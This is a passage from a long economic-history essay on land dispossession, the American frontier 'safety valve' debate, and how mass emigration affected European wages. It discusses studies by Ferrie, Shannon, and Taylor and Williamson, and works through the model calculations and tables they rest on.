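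The raid-or-trade model explains part of this, because the Aboriginal groups were small and the settlers soon outnumbered them. It doesn't explain why nobody offered to buy land in the early years, when a handful of colonists would have gained from a cheap agreement. Arthur later called the lack of a treaty a fatal error. In *Possessing the Pacific* (2007), Banner compares Australia with New Zealand, where the British did buy land. Māori were formidable in war, and they grew crops that Europeans recognised as farming. Power was only part of the difference, because British officials thought that people who did not farm could not own land.

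### The Great Plains after the bison

The United States bought land on the eastern edge of the Plains before it fought there. According to the Independent Institute, the Santee, or eastern Dakota, sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for $1,410,000, or about 6 cents an acre. The government then failed to pay what it owed, and after a crop failure in 1862 the hungry Dakota went to war. The army hanged 38 Dakota men. Macmillan's *The Civil War and Indians on the Plains* describes how Congress cancelled its treaties with the Dakota, revoked their payments and expelled them from Minnesota.

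Further west, people depended on the bison for food, clothing, shelter and tools. A common estimate for the early nineteenth century is 30 million bison, but some estimates are twice that. In 1889 the zoologist William Hornaday counted only about 1,100. Bison had been declining for decades, and the final collapse came quickly after 1871, when tanneries learned to make good leather from the hides. A hide sold for as much as $3.50, and a hunter might kill more than a hundred animals in a day.

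The Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867 let the southern Plains nations keep hunting below the Arkansas River as long as the buffalo herds were large enough to justify it. By destroying the herds, hide hunters also ended this right. The Cheyenne, Kiowa and Comanche attacked the hunters in 1874, and the army had defeated the three nations by the following year. Settlers could then move freely into a region from central Kansas to central Texas, according to American Heritage's *Prelude To War*. Many officers welcomed the slaughter, but historians disagree about how far the army planned it, since the price of leather gave the hunters reason enough to kill the buffalo.

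The government also used hunger to take land from the Lakota, or western Sioux. An 1868 treaty had reserved the Black Hills for them and required three-quarters of adult men to consent to any sale. Prospectors then found gold there. After the Lakota and their allies defeated George Custer's cavalry in 1876, Congress cut off rations to the Lakota until they gave up the hills. About a tenth of the men signed an agreement to do so. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation for the land, but the Lakota have refused the money because they want the hills back.

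Some effects of the slaughter have lasted more than a century. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2024) compares Native nations that had relied on the bison with others that had not. People in the bison nations had been among the tallest in the world, usually a sign of good childhood nutrition. Among those born after the slaughter, this advantage had disappeared. By the early 1900s, the share of children who died was also higher in the bison nations than in the others, by 16 percentage points.

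In an earlier version of the study, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022) found that average income per head in the bison nations has been 28% lower since the middle of the twentieth century. Differences in farm productivity, self-government or federal land policy did not explain the gap. Their evidence suggests that a lack of credit made it harder for people to take up other work or to emigrate, the usual remedy when a region loses its livelihood. The loss of the bison may not account for the whole 28%, because the Plains nations also went through some of the longest wars. But the drop in height among people born after the slaughter is hard to explain by differences that existed before it.

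### How much land Native nations lost

After the wars, Native nations continued to lose land through legislation. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many reservations into individual plots and opened the "surplus" land to outsiders. An often-cited figure for the resulting loss is 90 million acres. Farrell, Burow and colleagues, in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021), tried to measure the total loss in what are now the 48 contiguous states. Their data cover 380 tribes, according to EcoWatch's *Dispossession, Forced Relocation Left Indigenous People to Suffer Ravages of Climate Crisis*. They used treaties, court records and tribes' own archives to find the counties where each tribe once lived, and compared these with census maps of recognised tribal land today.

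The area with at least one tribe present fell from 7.0 million square kilometres to 427,000, a loss of 93.9%. News reports usually give 98.9%, a figure that counts the same land once for every tribe that used it. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land. Among those that do, the average tribe holds 2.6% of its former area and the median tribe 0.4%. The average distance between old and present lands is 239 kilometres, but some of the Modoc ended up in Oklahoma, more than 2,500 kilometres from their home on the border of California and Oregon.

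These percentages are rough. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county even if a tribe had lived in only part of it, which exaggerates the original area and therefore the loss. Gaps in the records understate the loss, as do the present-day figures for Oklahoma, which include large districts where outsiders own most of the land. These errors are unlikely to change the finding that nearly all the land was lost.

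The land that tribes have now also gets about 23% less rain than their former land and has nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C). It is 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. But it is lower and less rugged, which may make it easier to farm, and its average wildfire risk is about the same.

### Land without the people on it

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe wrote that settler colonialism "destroys to replace" (quoted in Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo). He argued that settlers wanted the land itself and had little use for the inhabitants' labour. That gave them a reason to get rid of the inhabitants by killing them, moving them or absorbing them into settler society.

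In the land-and-labour model, a conqueror who takes 100 units of land and leaves the 100 workers there can collect 40 units of the crop a year in land rent. If he drives them out and brings in nobody else, he gets nothing. If he replaces them with 100 of his own people, the rent is still 40, but his people also earn the 60 units that used to go to the inhabitants. So removal is profitable for a society that has plenty of settlers, or a use for the land that needs few workers. The United States had plenty of settlers, while Tasmania's colonists used the land for sheep and had convicts to tend them.

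British India had neither on any comparable scale. The East India Company, a trading company with its own army, took over tax collection in Bengal in 1765. In 1793 it fixed the land tax there at about ten-elevenths of the rents landlords received from their tenants. This income depended on millions of people continuing to farm. Even in 1901, fewer than 200,000 of India's 294 million people were European, and most Indians still lived where their families had lived before the conquest.

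People who were left on their land were not necessarily treated well. During the Bengal famine of 1769–70, the East India Company kept collecting taxes while people starved. Estimates of the dead go up to 10 million, although many historians now think that is too high. British rule also displaced some people, especially in the forests and hills.

India alone does not prove Wolfe right, because the British probably could not have replaced its people even if they had wanted to. India had a dense farming population with long exposure to the diseases that devastated North America, and its states could field large armies. The claim that settlers never wanted Native labour is also exaggerated, since ranches in northern Australia and California relied on it. But the general pattern of removal fits Wolfe's argument well.

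### The Highland Clearances

Landlords sometimes had the same reasons to remove people of their own nation. In the Scottish Highlands, most small farmers rented their land from year to year or on short leases. Many believed that generations of service to a clan chief gave them a right to stay, but the courts did not recognise this right. From the later eighteenth century, sheep farmers from further south offered far more rent than these tenants could pay, and landlords began to clear whole valleys. The Sutherland estate alone moved roughly 6,000 to 10,000 people between 1807 and 1821, mostly to small plots on the coast. Its agents burned houses to stop families from going back.

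Emigration was open throughout, and thousands of Highlanders had already gone to North America, but this did not protect those who stayed from being removed. Suppose that 100 tenants on 100 units of land pay 40 units of rent in total, and that a sheep farmer who needs five shepherds offers 60. The landlord gains 20 by clearing the land. If ten of the tenants have already left for Canada, weaker competition for land lowers the total rent to about 37.6, and the landlord gains 22.4 by clearing it. So an outlet such as emigration can raise the incomes of the remaining tenants and also give their landlord slightly more reason to remove them.

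Landlords sometimes wanted people to stay in the country. In the early 1800s, those on the west coast and in the islands made large profits from kelp, seaweed that their tenants gathered and burned to produce alkali for soap and glass. They needed many workers and supported an 1803 law that made the Atlantic crossing more expensive. After the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s, the owners of many of these estates saw their tenants as a burden. After the potato crop failed in 1846, some landlords paid for tenants' passage to Canada or Australia. John Gordon of Cluny shipped about 1,700 people from his Hebridean islands to Quebec in 1851, some of them by force.

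Parliament gave small tenants in the Highlands secure tenure in 1886, after years of rent strikes and land occupations. By then the largest clearances were over, and the law did not return the land that earlier families had lost.

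## Turner's safety valve and its tests, 1893 to the present

In 1890 the US Census Office found that western settlement had become too scattered for it to draw a frontier line on the map. Frederick Jackson Turner, a historian at the University of Wisconsin, took this as the end of the first period of American history. In July 1893 he told a conference in Chicago that the existence of "an area of free land", and the advance of settlers into it, "explain American development". Newspapers barely mentioned the talk (Nugent 2019, *Does Turner Still Live?*), but the idea caught on after 1900 and historians argued about it for the rest of the century. The safety valve was among the parts they disputed most, though Turner had written rather little about it.

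### What Turner claimed

Most of Turner's thesis concerned politics and national character. He thought that the frontier had made Americans individualistic, practical and restless, and had drawn the states together into a nation. He called the promotion of democracy the frontier's most important effect. Turner hardly mentioned wages in the 1893 talk, which he reprinted in *The Frontier in American History* (Turner, 1920). He came closest when he wrote that while free land lasts, "the opportunity for a competency exists" (enough property to live on independently), and that economic power brings political power.

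Turner made the claim about wages in a 1903 essay. He wrote that whenever "capital tended to press upon labor" in the East, workers had a "gate of escape" to the frontier, and that men would not accept "inferior wages" when they could have land for the taking. By 1910 he was writing about "the former safety valve of abundant resources" and warning that American classes were growing apart without it. He also thought immigrants were replacing older American workers in the cities and lowering the standard of living there.

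The 1903 passage resembles Wakefield's complaint about the Swan River colony, except that Turner sympathized with the workers rather than their employers. The threat of leaving can raise wages even if few workers leave, but a Massachusetts mill hand who could not afford the journey or the farm could not credibly make that threat. Turner gave no wage figures and no count of the workers who had gone west.

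Turner's wider thesis does not depend on the safety valve, since the frontier could have made Americans more individualistic without affecting wages in Boston. Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse, in *Frontier Culture* (2020), found that people in counties that spent longer on the frontier are more individualistic today, by measures such as opposition to taxes and redistribution.

Turner's closing date was also too early, if closing means that settlers could no longer get land. By commonly cited totals, settlers made about 1.4 million homestead claims from 1862 to 1900 and another million from 1901 to 1913, or roughly twice as many a year. According to Nugent, the government issued more homestead patents (final titles) between 1900 and 1920 than in the previous forty years, although some went to people who had made their claims before 1900. Turner knew settlement was continuing. He described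 20,000 people waiting at the boundary for the opening of Oklahoma in 1889, and hundreds of thousands of farmers leaving the Middle West for Canada. He took the crowds as a sign that good land was running out, and much of what remained was dry. Still, comparing wages or strikes before and after 1890 cannot test the safety valve, because settlers were taking up land in both periods.

### The attack, 1935 to 1945

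The safety valve became a political argument during the Great Depression. Franklin Roosevelt said in 1932 that there was "no safety valve in the form of a Western prairie" for people whom the eastern economy had thrown out of work. *Economic Validity of the Safety-Valve Doctrine* (1941) lists other politicians and advisers who used the loss of free land to justify new economic legislation, including Henry Wallace, Roosevelt's vice-president. In the same years, historians and economists began to check whether the valve had ever worked.

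In articles published in 1935 and 1936, Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison looked for wage earners among the people who had gone west from a handful of New England cities. They searched newspapers for migrants' names and found too few wage earners to count as a noticeable part of the movement. Ferrie (1997) points out in *Migration to the Frontier in Mid-Nineteenth Century America* that this method could find a labourer only if a newspaper had printed his name. Goodrich and Davison knew it would be better to take workers' names from one census and look for them in the next. But that meant "searching for them in the haystacks of succeeding enumerations", which in the 1930s they thought impossible.

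Murray Kane argued in 1936 that most labourers were too poor to save the cost of moving and did not know how to farm. Buchanan had made the second point about city mechanics in his veto of 1860. If Kane was right about their savings, workers would have been least able to move in a depression, when they most needed to. Sales of public land fell from about 20 million acres in 1836 to under 6 million in 1837, the year of the financial panic, and to about 3.4 million in 1838. Speculators had bought much of the land sold in 1836, so the figures exaggerate the fall in settlement, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more workers left for the frontier in bad times.

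Clarence Danhof, an economist, studied what it cost to make a farm. In 1941 he estimated that a settler in the 1850s needed about $1,000 to start one of 80 acres, at a time when a labourer who found steady work at a dollar a day earned about $300 a year. He concluded that eastern mechanics had taken part in the migration "only on a small scale". An older budget shows where the money went. Oliver, in *Costs of Starting a Farm in Illinois in 1843*, gave these prices for 80 acres of prairie:

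| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Land at $1.25 an acre | $100 |
| 10,000 fence rails | $100 |
| Hauling the rails three miles | $80 |
| Building the outer fence | $12 |
| Fencing the land into 20-acre fields | $96 |
| Breaking the prairie at $2.50 an acre | $200 |
| Seed corn | $6 |
| Seed wheat | $64 |
| Total of these items | $658 |

The total doesn't include a house, animals, tools, or food for the first year. Open Valley's *rates to hired labor* quotes a New York farmer who in 1844 put a hired man's wages at $120 a year, so the total would have taken more than five years of his entire pay. Land accounts for only 15% of the total, so when Congress made land free in 1862, it removed one of the smaller costs of becoming a farmer.

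But about three-quarters of the $658 is for fencing and ploughing, which Oliver priced as if the settler had hired people to do it. A family with time and a team of oxen could split its own rails and plough a few acres a year, and it could rent land instead of buying. Ferrie cites tenancy rates of 15 to 24% in four counties of Iowa and Illinois, and notes that many common labourers had savings accounts or owned part of a house. Even critics of the safety valve conceded that many city people were at most a generation away from farming. So the cost of a farm must have kept many labourers in the East, but some could have met it, and someone needed to find out how many had done so.

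Fred Shannon, a historian of American farming, made the broadest attack. Settlers had completed only 372,659 homesteads by 1890. Even at five people each, those homesteads would have held fewer than 2 million people, while the population had grown by more than 30 million since 1860. But homesteads were only part of the new farmland, since many settlers bought from railways, states or speculators. The number of farms rose by 3.1 million between 1850 and 1890, although some of the increase came from splitting up southern plantations among tenants. In "A Post Mortem on the Labor-Safety-Valve Theory" (1945), Shannon estimated that at least twenty farm people had moved to town for every industrial worker who moved to the land. He argued that if there was a safety valve, it was the city, which took in people the countryside could not support.

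He also cited the great strikes of the late nineteenth century as evidence that the frontier had not prevented labor unrest. He thought the theory was dead and wrote, "Let those who will consult the spirit rappers to bring forth its ghost," a line that Murphy and Zellner (1959) quote at the start of *Sequential Growth, the Labor-Safety-Valve Doctrine and the Development of American Unionism*.

### The revival, 1958 to 1962

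Shannon's ratio of twenty to one is strong evidence against the direct safety valve, which needs poor wage earners to move to the frontier themselves. It is much weaker evidence against the indirect one. Suppose a hundred farm children in an eastern district come of age each year, and the district has work for forty. If thirty take up land in the West, the other thirty go to the city; without the West, all sixty go. In both cases people move from farm to city and no city worker goes west, but without the West city employers would have twice as many newcomers to choose from and could pay them less.

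Norman Simler reopened the question in 1958, and Murphy and Zellner followed a year later. In 1962 Ellen von Nardroff reviewed the whole dispute in an article subtitled "the life, death, reincarnation, and justification of a theory". This work produced the argument that it doesn't matter who moves, as long as labour markets are connected. If a farmer's son goes to Iowa when he would otherwise have taken a job in a shoe factory, the factory has to raise its pay a little to draw a worker from another trade, whose employer then has the same problem. Wages rise somewhat throughout the region, including for people who have never thought of leaving.

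Ferrie says this view has largely prevailed. The expansion must have kept eastern wages higher than they would have been without it, unless labour and goods markets were both completely divided by region and by industry.

Murphy and Zellner also thought the emphasis on farms was too narrow. They described the frontier as adding one "slab" of resources after another to the national economy. Many of these regions could support towns and factories as well as crops, and each offered new opportunities for investment. They contrasted this with Russia, where the territory gained by expansion could generally produce a narrower range of goods. On this view, a machinist who moved to a factory in Chicago was using the frontier as much as a farmer who moved to Nebraska.

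They connected this growth with the weakness of American unions. In their view, workers organise when they earn much less than they think they should, whatever their actual wages. They put union membership in the 1880s at probably much less than 1%, which is too low for the peak year of 1886, when the Knights of Labor alone had about 700,000 members. They also admitted that strike statistics go back only to 1880, so it is hard to say whether labour relations were more peaceful when the frontier was more open. It is easier to test whether the frontier kept wages up. The West also had bitter strikes, such as that of the Idaho silver miners in 1892, and a frontier could even make workers more discontented by raising their hopes.

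### Immigrants, cheap food and connected markets

Some direct evidence suggests that the markets were connected. The economic historian Robert Margo collected wage records from before the Civil War. His *Labor Market Integration Before the Civil War* reports that real wages in the North were at first highest on the frontier, which was then the Midwest, and tended to fall relative to those in the Northeast as workers moved west. His *The Farm-Nonfarm Wage Gap in the Antebellum United States* adds that within a local area, farm and non-farm workers of comparable skill earned about the same, and that any gaps were short-lived. So a farmer's son and a factory hand who lived near each other were probably competing for the same jobs.

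The connections were weaker over long distances. Margo found larger gaps between farm and non-farm pay for the country as a whole, and real wages in the South fell well below those in the North from the 1830s. His results for the North also don't show how much the Northeast gained. A wage gap between two regions can close because wages rise in the old region or fall in the new one. If the new region is small, most of the change will happen there.

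Immigration is a more serious difficulty. If the frontier raised American wages, higher wages would have attracted more people from Europe, and their arrival would have pushed wages back down. In the land-and-labour model, increasing the land by a ninth raises the wage by 4.3% if the number of workers stays the same. The table shows what happens if immigrants respond to the higher wage.

| Extra immigrants for each 1% rise in wages, as a share of the workforce | Final rise in the real wage | Extra workers |
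|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 0% |
| 2.5% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 11.1% |

If 2.5% more workers come for each 1% rise in wages, half the gain disappears. If the supply of immigrants is unlimited, the frontier makes the country larger without making its workers better off. The immigrants gain instead, and perhaps so do the workers they left behind in Europe, who have fewer competitors. Wilmot Horton's committee had feared the same refilling by new arrivals in England.

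About 2.6 million immigrants came to the United States in the 1850s, equal to 11% of its 1850 population and enough to affect wages. Only those who came because the frontier had raised wages reduced the safety valve's effect. Many others were escaping famine or political trouble and would have come anyway, and some went straight to the West. But a good many probably did come because of the higher wages, and the frontier probably raised wages by much less than it would have if the population had been fixed.

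Immigration also complicates the idea that the frontier must have helped eastern workers. Without the West, the country would have had less land, but fewer immigrants would have come, so those workers might have been only slightly worse off. The argument of 1958 to 1962 gives good reason to think that the frontier raised wages, but almost no idea of how much.

The frontier could also affect eastern workers without anyone leaving the city. New western farms sold grain and meat in the East, which made food cheaper but hurt eastern farmers, some of whose children then had to look for work in mill towns. Lewis (1979), in *Explaining the Shift of Labor from Agriculture to Industry*, modeled the American economy between 1869 and 1899 to estimate the effects of more land and better farming. His main result was that the extra land probably reduced the share of workers in agriculture, which is awkward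 for believers in the safety valve.

The reason is that people don't eat much more food when it gets cheaper. If a country can't sell its surplus abroad, more land lets fewer farmers feed everyone, and the rest have to find other work. More land draws workers into farming only if the country can export the surplus at a steady price. The United States was a large exporter, and when Lewis assumed open trade throughout, his results supported an indirect safety valve. But he also calculated that if farm productivity had been only about 6% lower in 1899, the country would have had no farm surplus to export. An America that had stopped adding land in 1869 would therefore have behaved more like a closed economy, with a larger share of its people needed on the farms.

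Lewis noted that the frontier could still have raised real wages in the cities by lowering food prices. In his model, farm prices in 1899 would have been about 19% higher without the growth in land and farm productivity since 1869. If food took half of a worker's budget, and shop prices had risen as much as farm prices, real wages would have been about 9% lower. This overstates the frontier's effect, because some of the gain came from better farming that didn't depend on new land, and because shop prices, which also include the cost of transport, milling and selling, would have risen less than farm prices. Even so, cheap food may have helped eastern workers as much as other workers leaving for the frontier did, and it also benefited Europeans who bought American wheat.

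### Following men from one census to the next

Ferrie returned to a question the economists had set aside: who had gone to the frontier? Computerised samples and indexes had made it practical to find the same people in successive censuses. He took a sample of men from the 1850 census, found 4,938 of them in the 1860 census, and compared where they lived, what they did and how much land and housing they owned. He set the edge of the frontier at 90 degrees west, roughly the longitude of Memphis and St. Louis. This broad definition includes western Illinois and most of Missouri, but he got similar results with two other definitions.

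Richard Steckel's 1989 study started from households in 1860 and looked for them in 1850. Searching in this direction made it hard to find young men who had not yet set up a household in 1850, and they were the people most likely to migrate. Only 3.7% of the men in Steckel's rural sample were under 25 in 1850, compared with 46.3% in Ferrie's sample and 47.2% in the free male population aged 10 to 65.

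Of the men who had been living east of the line, 7.7% had crossed it by 1860. These 358 frontier migrants came from the following places:

| Where they lived in 1850 | All frontier migrants | Labourers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Rural areas | 272 | 108 |
| Towns under 2,500 | 23 | 11 |
| Towns of 2,500 to 9,999 | 18 | 4 |
| Cities of 10,000 to 49,999 | 19 | 11 |
| Cities of 50,000 or more | 26 | 13 |
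| Total | 358 | 147 |

Ferrie counted every separately listed town as urban, however small. On that definition, 24% of frontier migrants came from urban places, compared with 33% of the whole sample, so townspeople were less likely to go than country people. The gap was smaller among labourers. Of those who moved to the frontier, 27% came from urban places, compared with 29% of all labourers in the sample.

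Labourers from the larger cities, however, were over-represented among those who moved, and Turner's argument depends most on them. In Ferrie's simplest regression, which controls for age, family size, distance from the frontier and other factors, labourers in general were 2.9 percentage points less likely to move than craftsmen and white-collar workers in rural areas, but labourers from places of 10,000 or more were 2.7 points more likely. This is a considerable difference, since only 7.7% of all the men moved.

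The finding also rests on very few people. Only 24 labourers in the sample moved to the frontier from places of 10,000 or more, and only 13 from cities of at least 50,000. With a count of 13, sampling error alone means the true rate could easily be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the rate in the sample. Matching people by name adds further errors, because labourers with common names are easily confused with other people. The finding is good evidence that Goodrich and Davison missed some urban labourers, but it is too weak to show that such labourers were a large part of the movement. The table suggests that they were not, since more than three-quarters of the migrants came from the countryside.

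The men who moved seem to have done well. In Ferrie's simple regression, moving to the frontier is associated with a 57% larger gain in real-estate wealth over the decade (a coefficient of 0.451 on log wealth), with a margin of error from about 7% to about 130%. Ferrie could measure only real estate, because the 1850 census did not ask about other property. A labourer who spent $300 of savings on a farm would therefore show a $300 gain, even though he was no richer than before.

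Another difficulty is that the migrants chose to go. If energetic men were more likely to move, they might have grown richer than their neighbours wherever they lived, and the 45% would overstate the frontier's effect. If men who had been making little progress were more likely to move, the figure would understate that effect. Ferrie dealt with this by jointly estimating who moved, how wealth grew among those who did, and how it grew among those who stayed. The method uses the patterns in who moved to estimate how migrants differed from other men in ways the census does not record.

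To separate the effect of moving from differences between the men who moved and those who stayed, he used three instrumental variables, which should affect wealth only by changing who moved. They were distance from the frontier, family size, and whether a man had already moved from one state to another before 1850. A man in Ohio was more likely to go than an otherwise similar man in Connecticut because the frontier was closer. It is doubtful that distance had no other effect on wealth, because land prices may have been rising faster in Ohio. A man who had moved before may also have differed in ambition from one who had not.

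With the correction, Ferrie found that the migrants gained less on the frontier than the men who stayed behind would have gained there, and that they would also have done worse than those men if they had stayed in the East. The simple comparison therefore probably understates how much moving helped them. Ferrie took this as support for the safety valve, because it means the frontier helped people who were doing badly.

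City labourers stood to gain most. Those who moved did better than rural craftsmen and white-collar workers who moved, while in the East labourers from the same cities fell behind. Ferrie estimated that an expected advantage of 50 percentage points in wealth growth raised the chance of moving by 1.2 percentage points. On his figures, the extra gain city labourers could expect is large enough to explain almost all their extra migration.

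This part of the study relies on data from only 24 labourers. One of the correlations that Ferrie's model estimates is −0.98, close to the limit of −1, which is often a sign that there are too few data for the method. The direction of the result is plausible, but the exact size of the gain to city labourers deserves little confidence.

Ferrie had fewer data for the 1860s, but they suggest that the opportunity was shrinking. He compared men who moved from urban areas to six western states and territories with men who stayed. Of these men, 9.3% moved in the 1850s and 5.4% in the 1860s. The earlier migrants' average real estate holdings rose from $30 to $680, while the later migrants lost an average of $596. But there were only 20 earlier migrants and 16 later ones, and the later ones began with an average of $3,448, so they were evidently not the same kind of people. Ferrie also used different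 eastern areas for the 1860s, three counties around New York City, and the Civil War disrupted migration.

His migration rate allows a rough estimate of how much the movement could have raised wages for those who stayed. If 7.7% of workers leave a farming region where 40% of income goes to land, wages there rise by 3.3%. If a tenth of income goes to land, as it might in an industrial region, wages rise by 0.8%. These gains are over a decade and don't account for births or immigration. The American population grew by more than a third in the 1850s.

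### Later studies

Evidence from other periods is mixed. Genealogies of nine families from the early years of the republic suggest that middle-class people made more use of the frontier than the poor did, which fits Danhof's argument about costs. In *Internal Migration in the United States* (2022), Ariell Zimran found that native-born white men who moved between counties from 1850 to 1940 had about the same occupational status as those who did not, or slightly lower. This fits Ferrie's finding that migrants were not an elite, although most of these moves had nothing to do with the frontier.

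Researchers have also disagreed about how well settlers lived. Some recent work suggests that many settlers on the Plains and in the Far West lacked the knowledge and skills to succeed there. Scott Carson's *In Support of the Turner Hypothesis for the 19th Century American West* (2018) answers this with evidence on net nutrition, meaning what the body has left from its food after work and illness. Net nutrition improved on the Central Plains in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and rural farm workers were better nourished than people elsewhere in the country. Farm workers live close to food, so these results may reflect farming more than the frontier. The evidence also describes people who moved west, and it doesn't show whether their departure raised wages in eastern cities such as Philadelphia.

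The direct safety valve seems to have been a minor part of the westward movement, though it did work for some of the people who used it. The indirect one very probably raised eastern wages, but only by a small amount because of immigration. No study of the frontier has measured that amount as directly as one would like, because every eastern city was connected to the West, leaving no similar city without a frontier for comparison.

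### Land that was not free

Like Turner's work, all these studies were about what western land did for people from the East. From the 1980s, the New Western historians objected to that starting point. Nugent sums up two of the objections to the phrase "free land": owning land and starting a farm on it usually cost a good deal of money, and people already lived there. Danhof had made the first point in 1941, but the second took longer to change how historians wrote about the West.

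Patricia Nelson Limerick's *The Legacy of Conquest* (1987) became the best-known statement of the new approach. She argued that the idea of a frontier makes sense only to someone looking west from the East. She preferred to study the West as a place, or many places, whose Native inhabitants "considered their homelands to be the center, not the edge". Her approach also dropped Turner's closing date of 1890, since the history of the West's people continued after it. For the thesis's 125th anniversary, Nugent asked several prominent historians about Turner. Most said that the thesis no longer guided their research or teaching, although one, Paul Hutton, still believed that Turner had been right.

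Turner knew that the land had been taken from Indians by war. He included "the Indian country" in his definition of the frontier, and after listing its successive boundaries he wrote that each "was won by a series of Indian wars". Yet he also described the West as "the richest free gift that was ever spread out before civilized man". He treated the wars as one of the difficulties of settlement, like forests and distance, and did not weigh the Indians' losses against its benefits.

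The objection does not refute the safety valve, since the effect on eastern wages was the same however the government got the land. But it does change the total of gains and losses. In the land-and-labour model, a country that acquires a ninth more land produces 4.30 more units of the crop. Its workers gain 2.58 and the owners of its old land lose 2.45, so those two nearly cancel. The remaining 4.17, nearly all of the country's gain, is the rent on the new land. If the country had paid that full rent to the prior inhabitants every year, it would have kept only 0.13.

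Workers would still have gained from a fair purchase of Native land if someone else had paid for it. Actual payments were far lower, and the wars and removals killed people, a loss that no rent could compensate. None of this appears in the evidence on migrants' wealth. The censuses of 1850 and 1860, on which Ferrie's study depends, left out most Native people because the government did not count "Indians not taxed".

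## National estimates of what emigration did to European wages, 1990s to the present

Studies of the American frontier looked for relief among workers in Boston and New York. But if immigrants took up many of the West's opportunities, some of the relief should have reached the places they came from, such as Norway or the west of Ireland. The effect should also be easier to detect in Europe, because the share of the population that left varied widely between countries, from almost none to a large part. Most of the national estimates date from the 1990s, when economists had comparable wage figures for enough countries.

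About 46 million Europeans left for the New World in the century before 1913, according to *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration* (Taylor and Williamson, 1994). Europe's population still grew from about 192 million in 1800 to 423 million in 1900, so roughly one person left for every five the continent gained. Malthus had said that there had been no large-scale trial of emigration, and this came close to being one.

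### Why departures rose and then fell

Ireland lost the largest share of its people, an average of 12 in every thousand each year between 1850 and 1913, according to Hatton (2010) in *The Cliometrics of International Migration*. Sweden and Norway lost nearly 5 per thousand a year from 1870, Germany and Belgium fewer than 2, and France fewer than 1. Irish emigration was already falling in the 1860s, and German and Norwegian emigration fell from the 1880s. Italian and Spanish emigration began to climb in the 1880s and kept rising until the First World War.

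In *What Drove the Mass Migrations from Europe in the Late Nineteenth Century?*, Hatton and Williamson (1992) studied eleven countries and found a common pattern behind these dates. Emigration rose steeply from a low level, stayed high for a while and then fell, all in about half a century. The rise came mainly from population growth about twenty years earlier. More births and fewer infant deaths produced a glut of young adults, who are the most willing to move for better pay. Hatton cites one estimate that half of these extra births ended in emigration.

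Poverty kept some people from leaving at first, as Malthus would have expected. In Italy and Spain, emigration increased as incomes at home rose, probably because more people could afford the fare. Earlier emigrants also sent money and prepaid tickets to their relatives, so each wave helped pay for the next. Ireland already had a large population abroad after the Famine of the 1840s, so poverty was less likely to keep its people from leaving.

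Emigration fell when wages at home caught up, so Wilmot Horton had been right that it would regulate itself, though this took most of a lifetime. In Hatton's summary of the evidence from twelve countries, a 10% rise in home wages relative to wages abroad eventually cut emigration by 1.27 per thousand people a year, about a quarter of Sweden's emigration rate. *After the Famine* (Hatton and Williamson, 1993) found that Irish emigration also declined as the wage gap narrowed. Emigration was highest in counties with low wages, large families and few smallholdings for young people to take over.

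### Putting the emigrants back

In 1882 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who shared Malthus's view of population, argued that emigration would cure the poverty of Sweden's farm workers. It's hard to check this kind of claim by comparing wages with migration, because people went where wages were high, and they went to the United States in booms and stayed away in slumps. Immigration and high wages therefore go together in the raw figures, even if each immigrant lowers wages a little.

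Taylor and Williamson instead estimated what would have happened to wages without the migration, for twelve European countries and five in the New World. For each country, they took the average rate of net migration between 1870 and 1910 and compounded it over the forty years. For Europe, they converted the missing people into missing workers, added those workers back to the 1910 labour force, and calculated how far wages would have fallen. For the New World, they did the reverse. They held technology, capital and prices constant.

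Ireland's figure can be worked out by hand. At 12 departures per thousand a year, a country's population after forty years is 38% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Taylor and Williamson cut recorded migration by a tenth to allow for returns that officials had missed, which lowers this to 34%. Emigrants were mostly young adults and 1.65 times as likely as other people to be in the labour force, but immigrants tended to start in the worst jobs, so Taylor and Williamson counted each as 0.8 of an average worker. Multiplying 34% by 1.65 and by 0.8 gives 45% more labour.

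The last step uses an elasticity, here the percentage by which wages fall when the labour supply grows by 1%. Their formula divides the share of income that does not go to labour by a measure of how easily employers can replace labour with land and capital, which they put at 0.62. A labour share of 0.57, towards the upper end of the range they used (0.41 for Belgium to 0.64 for the United States), reproduces their result. The elasticity is then 0.43 divided by 0.62, or 0.69, so 45% more labour lowers wages by 31%.

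This arithmetic contains two errors, which nearly cancel in Ireland's case. It understates the fall in wages by adding only 38% to the population, when a population that has lost 38% must grow by 62% to recover. It also applies the elasticity to the whole change at once, which exaggerates the fall because each further 1% of labour cuts a wage that is already lower. A more careful calculation gives a fall of 32%.

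The measure of replacement is a bigger worry. Taylor and Williamson estimated it in three ways and got 0.22, 0.62 and 0.87. The highest value would make the Irish figure 22%. The lowest would make it 89%, which nobody could believe. Their results for 1910 also changed between the 1994 draft and the published article, Taylor and Williamson (1997), which Hatton summarises:

| Wages in 1910 without migration since 1870 | 1994 draft | 1997 article |
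|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 31% lower | 24% lower |
| Italy | 23% lower | 22% lower |
| Great Britain | 7% lower | 5% lower |
| United States | 12% higher | 9% higher |
| Australia | 22% higher | 17% higher |
| Argentina | 36% higher | 27% higher |

The draft also puts Swedish wages 10% lower. An older model by Urban Karlström put the effect at 9% by 1890, so the two estimates are fairly close despite their different methods.

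Taylor and Williamson were mainly interested in convergence, the narrowing of wage gaps between countries. New World wages were on average 96% higher than European ones in 1870 and 79% higher in 1910. The draft estimates that without migration the gap would have widened to 134%. The spread of wages across all seventeen countries fell by 28%, and without migration it would have risen by 25%. On the logarithmic scale they used, migration therefore accounts for 168% of the convergence. A share above 100% means other forces were pushing wages apart. The published article lowered the 168% figure to 125%.

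Neither percentage is direct evidence that emigration raises wages. As Hatton points out, most studies of this type assume that employers will hire more workers only at a lower wage. The calculation shows how large the effect would be if that assumption is true and the elasticity is about right.

### Why income per head rose much less

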